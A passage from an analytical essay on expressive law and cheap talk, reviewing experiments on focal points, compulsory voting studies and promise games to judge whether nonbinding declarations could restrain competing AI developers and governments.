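The first row shows how often players who received no message made the choice that a message would have recommended. All three kinds of message had a statistically significant effect. The spinner produced an increase more than half as large as the largest one, even though everyone could see that it was random. The leader chosen by quiz had a reliably larger effect than the spinner, but the smaller gap between the spinner and the leader chosen by lot could have been due to chance.

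Players also came to see following the message as fair. On a seven-point fairness scale, they rated an opponent's choice 5.3 on average when it matched the message and 4.5 when it didn't. An arbitrary signal apparently created a mild sense of obligation within an hour. Still, players ignored even the best-qualified leader about a quarter of the time, with only a dollar or two at stake.

None of these messages was a law, so McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, tested legal rules in two imagined disputes. In one, 361 people recruited online read that they had adopted a kitten, that it had been stolen, and that a stranger named Morgan had then bought it in good faith. Each reader chose whether to insist on keeping the cat or give in, and Morgan faced the same choice. Some readers learned that an old court case made Morgan the owner, and others that no court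 had decided the question. All of them learned that suing would cost too much and that the police would not get involved.

The experimenters then varied what would happen if both people insisted, as in the example of the sturdy cars. In the coordination version, the cat would go to a distant shelter and might be destroyed, a loss of $200 for each person. In the prisoner's dilemma version, it would go to a responsible owner far away, which was worth $50 to each of them, while giving in to someone who insisted was worth nothing.

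In the other dispute, 92 law students imagined negotiating a contract in which only the remedy for a breach was unsettled, and the two sides wanted different remedies. Some students learned that the other side's preferred remedy was the legal default, which would apply if the parties chose nothing else. Nobody can break a default rule, so it carries no sanction. In the coordination version, both sides preferred either remedy to having no contract. In the prisoner's dilemma version, each side preferred having no contract to accepting the other's remedy.

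| Dispute | Insisted, no rule | Insisted, rule favored the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, coordination | 44% | 27% |
| Cat, prisoner's dilemma | 66% | 64% |
| Contract, coordination | 72% | 42% |
| Contract, prisoner's dilemma | 90% | 78% |

If people had given in out of respect for law, they should have done so in both versions of each dispute. The drop was larger in the coordination game than in the prisoner's dilemma, by about 15 percentage points in the cat dispute and 18 in the contract dispute, and McAdams and Nadler attribute this difference to salience. The contract result is statistically stronger, though it comes from only about 23 students per group. In the cat study, the rule made a significant difference within the coordination game, but the contrast between the two games could have been chance (p = 0.12).

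In the cat study, the law had virtually no influence on the 97 readers who said they had made the choice they thought was deserved, even when insisting on it put the cat's life at risk. A developer convinced that it alone can be trusted with powerful AI might be just as hard to influence.

### When a rule becomes a focal point

The experimenters had arranged conditions that suited the theory. McAdams and Nadler expect a rule to work through salience only if the parties want to avoid the same outcome, the rule is well known, people understand it the same way, and nothing more conspicuous suggests a different course.

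One person may lack the interest in coordinating that everyone else shares. McAdams imagines people in a state of nature disputing over firewood. Most would rather give way than fight, but an exceptionally strong fighter may expect to gain from every fight. That person has no reason to coordinate, so only a sanction would change their behavior. A developer far ahead of its competitors could be in a similar position.

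For a rule to be public, each person must have heard of it and have reason to think that the others have heard of it and are counting on it. Clarity matters for the same reason, and an ambiguous sign can be worse than none. The two drivers at the crossing collide a quarter of the time without a sign, but every time if each reads the sign as giving them priority.

Rival messages are probably the most common obstacle. McAdams describes a society choosing among three systems of measurement, each with many supporters already. One more endorsement changes nothing unless its source stands out from the rest. Settled custom is also a strong obstacle. If everyone already drives on the right, an unenforced announcement in favor of the left will probably fail.

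People may also reject a recommendation that always favors the same side. In another of Van Huyck's experiments, pairs could divide the gains 7–3, 5–5 or 3–7. More than half the players kept to the equal split when the recommendation favored the same side every time, but all the players eventually followed it when the experimenters alternated which side came out ahead. Countries that expect an international rule to favor the same few states every time have a similar reason to look for another solution.

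### What custom can do, and what the theory rules out

People often coordinate without the law. Robert Ellickson's *Order Without Law* (1991) described how ranchers in Shasta County, California, settled disputes over stray cattle by neighborly custom, often without knowing the law. If custom can produce the same order as a legal rule, the rule may account for little of the order found where it applies.

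McAdams concedes that the state is not the only source of focal points. In one of Schelling's examples, a bystander steps into a traffic jam and starts directing cars, and the drivers obey because each can see that the others are watching the same person. But McAdams argues that law usually has advantages over private speech. It gets more publicity, it stands out from other messages, and officials gain a reputation for being followed when people have followed their earlier announcements. He also thinks law can speed up a custom that is still forming, or settle cases that custom leaves unclear, such as who owns an animal that has wandered off for months.

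Law can also give people a distinction to build a custom on. In McAdams's version of the firewood dispute, people who see no difference between themselves and their opponents fight in one encounter out of nine. Once everyone notices that one party already holds the wood and the other is challenging for it, a custom can form in which the holder insists and the challenger yields, and the fights stop. A rule that defines who counts as the holder can therefore change conduct without telling anyone what to do.

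Ellickson's point is partly encouraging for nonbinding declarations. If a bystander can direct traffic, a group of scientists may be able to create a focal point without a parliament. But a declaration lacks some of the advantages that McAdams claims for law. He thinks even a penalty nobody expects to face makes a rule more distinctive, and that the chance of punishment gives people a reason to find out what the rules are. An AI company has less reason to study a declaration than a law, and it has several declarations to choose from.

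Posner complains that the wider family of game-theoretic models of social norms "seemed to be able to explain too much". Someone who already knows how people behaved can usually invent a game that fits that behavior. Such models are better at showing that cooperation is consistent with self-interest than at showing that self-interest requires it.

McAdams's best answer to Posner is that his theory predicts when a rule will have no focal effect, as well as when it will. It should have none where one choice is best whatever others do, and the 2008 experiments tested both predictions. But this answer works only where experimenters set the payoffs. Anyone applying the theory to AI developers has to decide what game the developers are playing before seeing what they do.

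### Which parts of AI policy are coordination problems?

Definitions and reporting formats are the most promising candidates for this kind of coordination. A developer may prefer an incident report form that suits its own records, but it also gains if twenty governments accept the same form. Governments gain too, because they can compare reports from different companies. This resembles the contract dispute, in which each side had a favorite remedy but both preferred either one to no deal. The Paris Declaration's commitment to publish test results in a standard format could therefore succeed without a penalty, if its signatories settle on one format and enough of the industry knows about it.

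Setting thresholds is partly a coordination problem too. McAdams and Nadler give the example of villagers who are exhausting the fish in a bay. They could limit the number of licenses, the size of each catch or the days on which anyone may fish. Even if they all prefer any of these limits to none and expect to deal with one another for years, they have to choose one, or they won't agree on what counts as cheating. Governments that want to register powerful models must similarly choose whether to define "powerful" by the computing power used in training or by tests of what a model can do. An official text that proposed one measure could settle the matter, even among governments that would have preferred the other.

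Schelling's remark about the white line down the middle of a road suggests that drafters have considerable but limited room in setting a threshold. Drivers on the narrow side will respect a line that is well off center, but they will ignore it if their cars no longer fit. Companies would probably also ignore a threshold so low that it covered every company's next product.

A declaration can make clear to everyone what a proper report looks like, but that salience doesn't give a developer a reason to file an honest report that will hurt it. A developer that reports an embarrassing failure may lose customers whether or not its competitors report theirs, so it can be better off concealing the failure in either case. The same problem arises with admitting inspectors and delaying a profitable model.

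There is some evidence that the distinction between coordination and conflict matters between states. McAdams and Nadler cite a 2004 study in which Tom Ginsburg and McAdams found that states were most likely to comply with decisions of the International Court of Justice in cases that required coordination. No central authority enforces those decisions, but they are legally binding, so states might comply less often with a nonbinding text.

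Red lines are harder to classify because it depends on what developers think will happen if everyone violates them. If each developer gains by violating them whatever its competitors do, developers are in a prisoner's dilemma and a declaration adds nothing. If they think a race would be the worst outcome for everyone, even worse than losing to a competitor, their situation looks more like that of drivers meeting at a crossing.

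But the crossing game doesn't support a universal prohibition. The priority sign works because it lets one driver go ahead. A sign telling both drivers to yield would fail, since a driver who believed the other would obey could insist and get 3 instead of 1. A red line likewise applies to everyone. A declaration that named one company or country to go first would fit the game better, but the others seem unlikely to sign it.

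A universal red line could sustain itself in an assurance game, where each party prefers restraint as long as the others show it. Suppose each of two developers gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If a developer thinks its rival has a 40 percent chance of holding back, it expects 1.6 from restraint and 1.8 from racing, so it races. At 60 percent, it expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.2 from racing, so it holds back. A declaration that raised each developer's confidence in the other from 40 to 60 percent would move both from racing to restraint without any penalty.

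These payoffs hold only if a developer would rather share a safe market than win a dangerous race, which is plausible for one that takes its own warnings seriously. It is harder for developers to be confident that their rivals will hold back, whether that confidence rests on a declaration or on the rivals' own promises, because laboratories work largely in secret. McAdams warns that people may choose the option that doesn't depend on others when a failed attempt to coordinate would hurt them badly. For a developer, that option is to keep racing, because holding back alone could lose it its whole business.

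## Evidence from laws with trivial penalties or none

To separate the effect of a law's message from the effect of its penalties, a researcher needs a law that changed while the penalties stayed much the same, a comparison group whose law didn't change, and a record of what people in both groups did. Surveys alone are not enough, since people can approve of a rule and still break it.

The older examples don't show that the law caused the change. Berkeley, California, passed a law requiring people to clean up after their dogs, hardly enforced it, and apparently got cleaner streets. But Funk (2004) pointed out in *Is there an expressive function of Law?* that nobody knows whether the streets were already getting cleaner, or whether streets in nearby cities got cleaner too.

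Compulsory voting laws provide better evidence because many governments rarely or never punish nonvoters, and officials count turnout at every election.

### The Swiss cantons

In 1951, five Swiss cantons (states) fined citizens who failed to vote. The fines were symbolic, mostly between one and five francs. Four of these cantons later abolished both the duty to vote and the fine. Funk compared turnout in those four with turnout in the other cantons in national parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999. On average, abolition lowered turnout by about 10 percentage points if every canton counts equally, and by about 6 if larger cantons count for more.

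The table gives Funk's estimates for each canton, in percentage points. The ranges come from the two ways of weighting.

| Canton | Duty ended | Last fine (francs) | Fall in turnout | Fall after allowing for the canton's own trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aargau | 1971 | 2–4 | 16.5–18.4 | 14.3–14.6 |
| St. Gallen | 1979 | 2–5 | 7.4–10.7 | 0.5 |
| Thurgau | 1985 | 1 | 4.7–7.9 | 1.0–4.2 |
| Zurich | 1985 | 5–10 | 0.7–1.5 | none (a rise of 5.2–5.7) |

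The result depends mostly on Aargau. Its turnout had moved in step with that of other cantons before the repeal, so the sharp fall afterwards is hard to attribute to an existing decline. In St. Gallen, a large drop came before the repeal and may have prompted it. An effect is hard to detect in the last column, because with only four law changes the trends absorb nearly all the variation Funk needs. Still, without Aargau the weighted average shrinks to about 3 points and could be due to chance.

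Aargau's result is harder to interpret because women gained the vote in Swiss national elections in 1971, the year of the repeal. Funk's method removes the nationwide effect of this change, but when so many new voters joined the rolls, turnout could have fallen further in a canton where most men had been voting. Schaffhausen, the fifth canton, also gained women voters but kept its duty to vote and its fine, and its turnout stayed comparatively high, which suggests that women's suffrage doesn't fully explain the drop in Aargau.

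Zurich had raised its fine to as much as 10 francs. Funk suspects that people there came to see the fine as the price of staying at home, much as the Israeli parents may have seen the fine for lateness. Zurich also had the lowest turnout of the four before its repeal. Across the cantons, turnout fell furthest where most people had been obeying. This makes sense, because repealing a duty can't change how people behave if they already ignore it.

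Funk doesn't think the loss of the fine itself explains the fall in turnout. A franc or two should matter less to people than a trip to the polling station, and turnout didn't measurably rise when cantons let people vote by post. But *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending* (Hoffman, León and Lombardi, 2015) cites a later Swiss study by Hodler and colleagues in which postal voting did raise turnout, which weakens the comparison.

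A tiny fine can also matter for reasons other than money. Cantons usually billed non-voters once a year or added the fine to their taxes, which reminded them of the duty. The collectors also learned who had not voted, and in some very small districts an officer came to the door. The published version, *Is There An Expressive Function of Law?* (Funk, 2007), nevertheless concluded that even a duty without a sanction might raise turnout more than making voting easier.

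The Swiss evidence for that conclusion is thin. Eight other cantons had a duty to vote in national elections with no fine, and two of them, Bern and Appenzell Ausserrhoden, abolished it during the period. *Asymmetric obligations* (Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch, 2011) reports that Funk found a significant fall in turnout only in cantons that had attached a symbolic fine. Two cantons are too few to be conclusive, and Funk had suspected that people might forget a duty that nobody enforced. But a nonbinding declaration on AI is more like the duty without a fine, because no official reminds developers each year that they broke it.

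### Duties that nobody enforces

The Indian state of Karnataka provides something closer to a pure test. In 2015 it made voting in local elections compulsory but set no penalty for not voting. Shane Singh and Reshikesav Rajan estimated that the law raised turnout in village elections by 6.5 to 14 percentage points, according to the University of Georgia's *‘Toothless’ compulsory voting can increase voter turnout*. Fear of a fine is an unlikely explanation, since there was none.

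The highest estimate, however, is more than twice the lowest. A new duty to vote also gives officials and candidates an occasion to urge people to vote, so publicity may account for some of the increase. Villagers can often see which of their neighbors turned up, so some may have voted because they feared disapproval. That is the mechanism McAdams describes, but it would be much weaker for conduct inside a closed laboratory.

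Belgium provides a test of what happens when such a law is removed. Flanders, its largest region, dropped the duty to vote in local elections in October 2024. *Abolishing Compulsory Voting* (Hooghe and Stiers 2025) reports that turnout fell by almost 26 percentage points. The duty had hardly been enforced. *Elections 2024*, a report by the Belgian news agency Belga, notes that nobody in Belgium is sanctioned for failing to vote, even where voting is compulsory.

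Brussels kept compulsory voting and voted on the same day, so it is a rough comparison. Turnout there was 80.6 percent, against barely 63 percent in Flanders (The Brussels Times, *Less than half of eligible voters went to the polls*). At the previous local election, 16 percent of Brussels voters had stayed away (The Brussels Times, *Why voting will remain compulsory in Brussels' local elections*, 2024). Turnout in Brussels therefore fell by about 3 points, and a similar decline in Flanders would leave more than 20 points of the Flemish fall unexplained.

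That is a very large effect for a duty without enforcement. But Brussels voters still faced a theoretical fine of €40 to €80, and Flemish voters may also have believed they could be fined until the duty ended. By repealing the duty, politicians also sent a public message that voting was optional, which is more conspicuous than never having had a duty.

Austria is an intermediate case. Its states introduced and repealed voting duties at different times, and officials almost never imposed the fines. Citizens could be excused by citing illness, work or a family matter, without proof. Hoffman and colleagues studied elections from 1949 to 2010 and estimated that the duty raised turnout from roughly 80 percent to 90 percent. *Compulsory Voting, Voter Turnout and Asymmetrical Habit-formation* (2017) compares only municipalities on either side of a border between two Austrian states and estimates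 a gain of just 3.4 percentage points. Neighboring towns are more alike than whole states, which is a reason to prefer the smaller figure, but news of a duty could also have crossed the border and shrunk the difference.

The people who voted because of these duties seem not to have felt strongly about voting either way. In Austria the effect appeared larger among people with no party, little interest in politics and little information about it. In Flanders, most people who stayed at home in 2024 gave practical reasons such as illness, holidays or other commitments, according to an official evaluation described in The Brussels Times' *Without mandatory voting young less educated voters tend to stay away*. McAdams's theory predicts this pattern, since a small change in expected disapproval should move people who were close to indifferent, which the leading AI developers are not.

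### What enforcement adds

The Swiss canton of Vaud enforced compulsory voting in federal referendums from 1925 to 1948, with a break during the Second World War. Police went to nonvoters' doors to collect a fine of two francs, about 125 percent of an unskilled worker's hourly wage. *Does Compulsory Voting Increase Support for Leftist Policy?* (Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid, 2015) estimates that the law raised turnout by about 30 percentage points, from roughly half of voters to more than four-fifths.

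This is three to five times the average effect that Funk found for symbolic fines. The comparison is loose because Vaud voted on referendums in another era, and because Flanders lost nearly as many voters when it repealed a duty it didn't enforce. Comparisons across many democracies since 1945 are more reliable. Turnout is about 7.5 to 10 points higher where voting is a duty without enforced penalties, and 14.5 to 18.5 points higher where the penalties are enforced. An unenforced duty therefore seems to raise turnout about half as much as an enforced one.

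Turnout kept declining in countries with an unenforced duty to vote, about as fast as in countries where voting was voluntary. It held steady where governments enforced penalties. The size of the fine made no detectable difference, but the state's ability to find and punish non-voters did make a difference.

Even Vaud's enforced duty to vote left no lasting habit. *Compulsory voting, habit formation, and political participation* (Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid, 2018) found that the 30-point gain in turnout disappeared quickly after the repeal. Turnout in the Austrian border towns also returned to its earlier level. If laws worked by making people value voting, some of the increase should have lasted. People seem to have responded to the rule only while it was in force.

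### Rules in the laboratory

Elections can't show whether the same people would have behaved differently under a different penalty. In *Why People Obey the Law* (2002), Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld varied the penalty directly in an experiment with 102 Swiss students. They put players in groups of three and gave each player 20 points, with each point worth about 45 cents. Players could keep their points or put them into a common fund, where every point earned half a point for each of the three. The group did best if everyone contributed everything, but each player did better by keeping all their own points.

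The "law" required players to contribute all 20 points. A player who did so lost a net 10 points, so a fine of 4 was too small to make obedience worthwhile and a fine of 14 was large enough. The experimenters imposed the law on some players and let others vote on it in their groups. The table shows the share of their points that players contributed.

| Fine for disobeying | Rule imposed | Group voted for the rule | Group voted against it |
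|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | | |
| Mild (4 points) | 38% | 64% | 22% |
| Severe (14 points) | 93% | 96% | 15% |

When the experimenters imposed the mild rule, contributions rose by 8 points, which could easily have been due to chance. With only 42 players, a small effect could have gone undetected, but a large one would probably have shown up. When a group adopted the same rule by vote, its members contributed nearly three times as much as members of groups that rejected it.

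Cooperative people might have both voted for the rule and contributed more, in which case the vote would only reflect their existing good intentions. Tyran and Feld could check this because every player had stated in advance what they would do under each result. Players who voted against the rule contributed 68 percent if it passed and 23 percent if it failed, while those who voted for it contributed 62 and 17 percent. The result of the vote therefore changed how much both groups contributed.

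It did so largely by changing what they expected of one another. Players thought the other two would pay in about 25 percent if neither had voted for the rule, and about 95 percent if both had. This is encouraging for the part of the Paris Declaration in which developers made their own promises, rather than the part leaders wrote for companies to follow. But the vote in the experiment bound the whole group, including players who had opposed the rule, whereas the declaration doesn't bind Google and Meta, which didn't sign it. Tyran and Feld's successful rule also kept its small fine, so they didn't test a promise without a penalty.

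Researchers disagree about whether a stated obligation has any effect without a fine. Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova ran experiments in which players learned that they were obliged to pay a minimum into a common fund, though nothing stopped them from paying less. Hermstrüwer and Khesali (2025), in *The Democracy Premium in Expressive Law*, cite this work as evidence that a nonbinding request significantly raises contributions. Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch, who built their own experiment on it, cite it as evidence that an obligation changes behavior when a weak incentive backs it but has no significant effect alone. Because they disagree about obligations without penalties, the case that matters most for a declaration, the Galbiati and Vertova results give little reason for confidence either way.

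Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch therefore attached a weak incentive to their obligations. In their experiment, 156 students in Bonn played in fixed pairs for ten rounds. Each player had 100 units per round and was obliged to pay in at least 80, or at least 20. Players faced a one-in-twelve chance of a check, which brought a small fine for paying in less than the minimum and a matching reward for paying in more. Even counting the fine and reward, a player lost 0.3 units on every unit paid in, so a selfish player would have paid in nothing.

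In the first round, pairs with the high obligation contributed a combined 150 units and pairs with the low obligation 106, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Over all ten rounds, the averages were 117 and 103, a gap that could be due to chance. The stated obligation had a strong effect at first, but it faded as players saw what their partners did.

In pairs with unequal obligations, players responded to their own obligation but not to their partner's. This suggests that the obligation worked more through their dislike of disobeying than by shaping what they expected from their partner. By the last round, about half the players with an obligation of 80 were paying in less than 20, compared with around 30 percent of those whose obligation was 20. Once players had broken the demanding rule, it restrained them less than a modest one would have. If developers soon crossed a strict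 red line, it might likewise lose its influence on them.

The effect of a mild fine can also fade, depending on how people understand the fine. In a French experiment with groups of four, a small charge on money that players kept for themselves raised cooperation only temporarily when the experimenter presented it as a sign of what was good for the group, but the effect lasted when it was presented as just a price. This is probably because a moral message, unlike a price, draws attention to the people who ignore it, which makes those who had been willing to cooperate feel foolish.

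Moral language also does little to help when people must sacrifice something to cooperate. Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch cite work by Iris Bohnet and Robert Cooter, who compared different kinds of game and found that expressive law had an effect only in a coordination game. This finding agrees with the crossing experiments.

### When people disagree about what is right

A declaration might have more effect where people are unsure what the rule should be, as they may be about some uses of AI. Yoan Hermstrüwer and Mahdi Khesali created such a situation in an experiment at a research institute in Bonn. Their 480 participants competed in pairs at counting zeros in tables of numbers, and the winner could then take any number of the loser's 10 points. Winners could thus follow either a norm against stealing or a norm in favor of rewarding hard work.

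Some participants first voted in groups of six on whether the winner was "allowed to take what they deserve". Only some of these voters ever learned the result. Nobody faced punishment.

| | Average taken (out of 10) | Winners who took something |
|---|---|---|
| No vote | 5.8 | 87% |
| Vote, result hidden | 6.2 | 87% |
| Vote, result announced | 4.7 | 75% |

Voting in private did not reduce taking, so thinking about the rule wasn't enough. Announcing the result reduced taking compared with a hidden vote (p = 0.01), but the evidence that it reduced taking compared with no vote is only suggestive (p = 0.069). Participants learned how many of the six had approved of taking, so the announcement didn't necessarily condemn it, and it is hard to know which part of the announcement changed their behavior.

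The announcement affected people who were inclined to take little but made no detectable difference to those inclined to take nearly everything. Hermstrüwer and Khesali regard this as an important limit on expressive law. The limit is serious for AI, where a prohibition has to restrain the developer most tempted to break it.

### Changing what people think others think

Tom Lane, Daniele Nosenzo and Silvia Sonderegger tested an earlier step in McAdams's argument in *Law and Norms* (2023) by measuring norms directly. They compared acts on either side of legal thresholds, such as limits on alcohol or speed. Driving slightly over a speed limit is hardly more dangerous than driving slightly under it, so a sudden jump in disapproval at the limit must come from the law. They surveyed about 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China on how socially appropriate various acts were, and rewarded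 answers that matched those of others. Disapproval generally jumped at the threshold.

This is good evidence that law can change norms, and the design is much cleaner than a comparison of countries. But the participants judged imaginary people and didn't have to obey anything themselves. Real limits on speed and alcohol also carry penalties, so we can't tell from the jump what a limit without a penalty would do. The study's most useful lesson for drafters may be that a precise number can create a moral distinction where the danger changes only gradually. The governments' AI texts of 2026 contain no such number.

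In June 2015 the US Supreme Court established a right to same-sex marriage, which didn't require private citizens to do anything. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2017) surveyed 1,063 people repeatedly before and after the ruling. People came to think that other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes didn't change. In a separate experiment, Tankard and Paluck led some people to expect a favorable ruling, and both perceived norms and personal attitudes shifted, so the two parts of the study agree only about norms.

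This result fits the attitudinal theory, which requires people to revise their beliefs about what others think but not to change their own minds. However, Americans know the Supreme Court well, and the ruling dominated the news. Tankard and Paluck also didn't measure whether anyone treated gay people differently afterwards.

Evidence from technical workers is rarer. Hermstrüwer and Khesali mention research by Yuval Feldman in which Silicon Valley engineers attributed their obedience to trade-secret law to their own moral principles. The same did not hold for illegal file sharing. The engineers may have cited principle because it is more flattering than fear of a lawsuit, but the contrast at least suggests that legality alone doesn't create a sense of obligation.

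### Schauer's case for coercion

The international lawyer Louis Henkin observed that nearly all states keep nearly all their legal obligations nearly all the time. In *The Force of Law* (2015), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that compliance alone does not show that law affects behavior. Most people would refrain from murder even if no law forbade it. A law has an effect only when people do something they would not have done without it, and it has authority of its own only when they do so because it is the law, rather than out of conscience, convenience or fear.

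Schauer accepted that a rule can be law without a sanction, and that some people obey the law just because it is the law. But he argued that such obedience is much less common than legal philosophers had supposed, once you exclude people who would have behaved the same way anyway. In his view, governments threaten penalties so often because they need to, and coercion explains most of law's effect on behavior.

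The voting studies partly address this. Villagers in Karnataka and voters in Flanders behaved differently after the law changed, so at least some of them were not just doing what they would have done anyway. They may have obeyed because they cared about their neighbors' opinion rather than out of respect for law, but their motive hardly matters to whether a declaration can change conduct.

Schauer's argument is stronger on the size of the effect. Tyran and Feld's severe fine raised contributions from 30 to 93 percent, while their imposed mild fine made no reliable difference. Unenforced duties to vote have about half the effect of enforced ones, and voting takes about an hour. The ratio would probably be lower if obeying meant that a company lost its lead over its competitors.

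The published record may also make the expressive theory look stronger than it is. Nobody has a list of the unenforced laws that changed nothing, and studies that find no effect are usually harder to publish. The null results that are available tend to appear in papers whose main finding is more positive, as with Tyran and Feld's imposed rule. Many field estimates also depend on a few legal changes, whose timing politicians chose.

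The positive results remain credible despite these caveats because they come from several countries and from both the adoption and the repeal of laws, and no single confound explains all of them. A reasonable reading is that when obeying is easy, an unenforced legal duty often raises compliance by several percentage points and sometimes by more, but that the gain ends when the duty does and may shrink sooner.

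### From voters to rival governments

The field studies share features that limit how far their results generalize. A legislature that people recognized as entitled to make rules for them had imposed the duty to vote, and obeying meant going to a polling station. The duty was also actual law, so citizens who felt they ought to obey the law had a reason to vote even if they cared little for elections.

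A nonbinding text between rival states has none of these advantages. No legislature has authority over both the United States and China. Either could lose a military or commercial lead through restraint, and would weigh that loss very differently from the loss of an hour on a Sunday. The text also creates no legal duty, so a government that takes pride in keeping its legal obligations can ignore it without breaking any of them.

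The laboratory studies don't fill the gap. They had no legislatures or statutes, but their participants risked only a few dollars, and nobody disputed the experimenter's right to set the rules. Even in these studies, among the rules without a severe penalty, the one that raised cooperation most was one the players had adopted themselves, by a vote that bound everyone in the group.

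## Costless promises between rivals

When companies and governments sign a declaration about their own conduct, they make promises to one another. Unlike the store sign and the spinner in the coordination examples, a rival has a stake in the outcome, so the listener has to ask why the rival wants to be believed.

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, binds no one and cannot be verified. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such a message can still matter a great deal if people respond to it. They imagine a job applicant who knows her own ability when the employer doesn't. If she would be miserable in a job that is too hard or too easy for her, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. But if the hard job pays better and nobody can monitor her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and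 the employer learns nothing from her claim.

Most relationships fall between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker whose interests partly conflict with the listener's can still convey some information, but only in broad categories. The closer their interests, the finer the categories can be.

Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator thinks every level equally likely and wants safeguards that match the danger, while the developer always wants them 0.1 lower. The developer can't credibly report an exact figure, because it would understate the danger. But it can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The regulator will then set safeguards at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". A developer whose model is at 0.8 wants safeguards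 at 0.7. It tells the truth because 0.85 is closer to that than 0.35, the level it would get by lying.

If the developer wants safeguards only 0.05 lower, it can credibly distinguish three levels of danger, and at 0.02 it can distinguish five. At 0.25 or more, it can convey nothing. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* also found, in the laboratory, that messages became less informative as preferences diverged. A declaration may therefore be vague because its signatories cannot credibly tell one another anything more precise, although they may also have wanted to promise very little.

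Even when their interests agree, rational players can always end up with a speaker who babbles and a listener who ignores everything. Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is absurd between people who share a language. In their view, people start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask whether the speaker would want them to believe it if it were false.

### Restrain or race

Each of the two developers again chooses between restraint and racing, this time with slightly different payoffs. If both restrain, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. A developer that restrains alone gets 0. The value of a promise depends on the remaining payoff, which a developer gets by racing alone.

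| Payoff from racing alone | Restraint pays if the rival restrains with probability above | Does a developer that plans to race want its promise of restraint believed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | No |
| 3 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 5 | Never | Yes |

Let q be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraining then gives 4q on average. If racing alone is worth 1, racing gives q + 2(1 − q), or 2 − q, so restraining is better once q exceeds a threshold of 0.4. If racing alone is worth 3, racing gives 2 + q, and the threshold rises to two thirds. If it is worth 5, racing gives 2 + 3q, so racing is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

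When a developer's payoff is 1 from racing alone and 2 from racing alongside its rival, a developer that plans to race wants its rival to race too, so it has no reason to promise restraint falsely. "We will restrain ourselves" is then what Farrell and Rabin call a self-signalling promise, which the speaker would want believed only if the speaker meant to keep it. The rival can therefore safely believe it. But these payoffs are unusual. They might arise if customers and governments punished a company that raced alone, but did nothing when every company raced.

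A payoff of 3 is more plausible, since a developer that races normally benefits when its competitor slows down. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that promises are worthless in this situation. Even a developer that plans to race would promise restraint, because it gets 3 if its rival holds back and only 2 if its rival races. The rival therefore learns only that the developer wants it to hold back, which it already knew.

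Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but suspect that talk would still "do a good deal" to bring about the better outcome. They reason that the promise is self-committing, meaning that a speaker who expects to be believed has an incentive to keep it. A developer that has convinced its rival gets 4 from restraint and 3 from racing. A developer has reason to lie only if it doubts its promise will work or decided to race before it spoke.

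When racing alone has a payoff of 5, the promise is not even self-committing. If a rival believes a developer's promise, the developer does best to break it, and the rival also does best to race.

### Experiments on promises

In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested Aumann's argument on 252 people in Barcelona. They played games in pairs where the cooperative choice was best for both but risky, and everyone wanted a cooperative partner. In some sessions, one player first marked a written message saying which choice they intended to make. Players met new, anonymous partners over ten rounds, so they had little chance to build a reputation.

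| Procedure | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|
| No message | 16% |
| Message, then choice | 86% |
| Choice, then message | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with message | 2% |

In one of the games, messages raised joint cooperation from 21 to 84 percent, although Aumann's argument implies they should have had no effect. That game had the same two-thirds threshold as the restrain-or-race game with a payoff of 3.

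In the prisoner's dilemma, senders promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time and kept the promise about one time in ten, so the players weren't simply reluctant to break a written promise. Their partners seldom believed them.

Cooperation became much less reliable when senders had to choose their action before writing the message and their partners knew it. Two of the six groups cooperated almost throughout, two soon stopped, and two remained mixed. This is discouraging for AI declarations, because a company has often ordered its chips and planned its next model long before its chief executive signs one.

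Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, got results much closer to Aumann's prediction. They ran ten-round sessions in Manchester in which both players typed their intentions at the same time. A player who cooperated earned 1,000 points if the partner also cooperated and nothing otherwise. In one game the cautious choice earned 800 points whatever the partner did, so a cautious player had nothing to gain from deceiving the partner. In the other it earned 900 if the partner cooperated and 700 if not, so even a cautious player wanted the partner to cooperate.

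| Reason to mislead the partner | Both cooperated, no messages | Both cooperated, with messages | Both kept a mutual promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 70% | 93% |
| Some | 5.5% | 18.5% | 25% |

Changing two payoffs by 100 points made mutual promises far less reliable. Players promised to cooperate about equally often in both games, so outsiders who counted only promises would not have noticed the difference in reliability.

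Charness repeated the less favorable game with his own procedure and got joint cooperation in 84 percent of pairs, so the payoffs can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps written messages are more convincing than typed ones, one promise is easier to interpret than two simultaneous ones, or the students in Barcelona expected more of each other. In a joint declaration, as in the Manchester experiment, everyone promises at once. But in an earlier experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, simultaneous promises worked better than one-sided ones, so simultaneity doesn't clearly explain the difference in results either.

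Clark and colleagues also tested a game in which promises were self-signalling, and the results were worse than the theory might suggest. Only about half of the players' announcements were promises to cooperate, and most players settled on the cautious outcome, which paid 900. Cooperating paid only 100 more, which may not have seemed worth the risk. Developers that think a race would be nearly as good as mutual restraint might likewise make no promise, even if others would believe it.

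### When both sides are afraid

Unlike real rivals, the players in these experiments knew each other's payoffs. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed that a little doubt about a rival's payoffs can start an arms race that almost nobody wants. In their model, two countries decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows what it would have to give up to build them, in money or other goals, but not what the other would have to give up.

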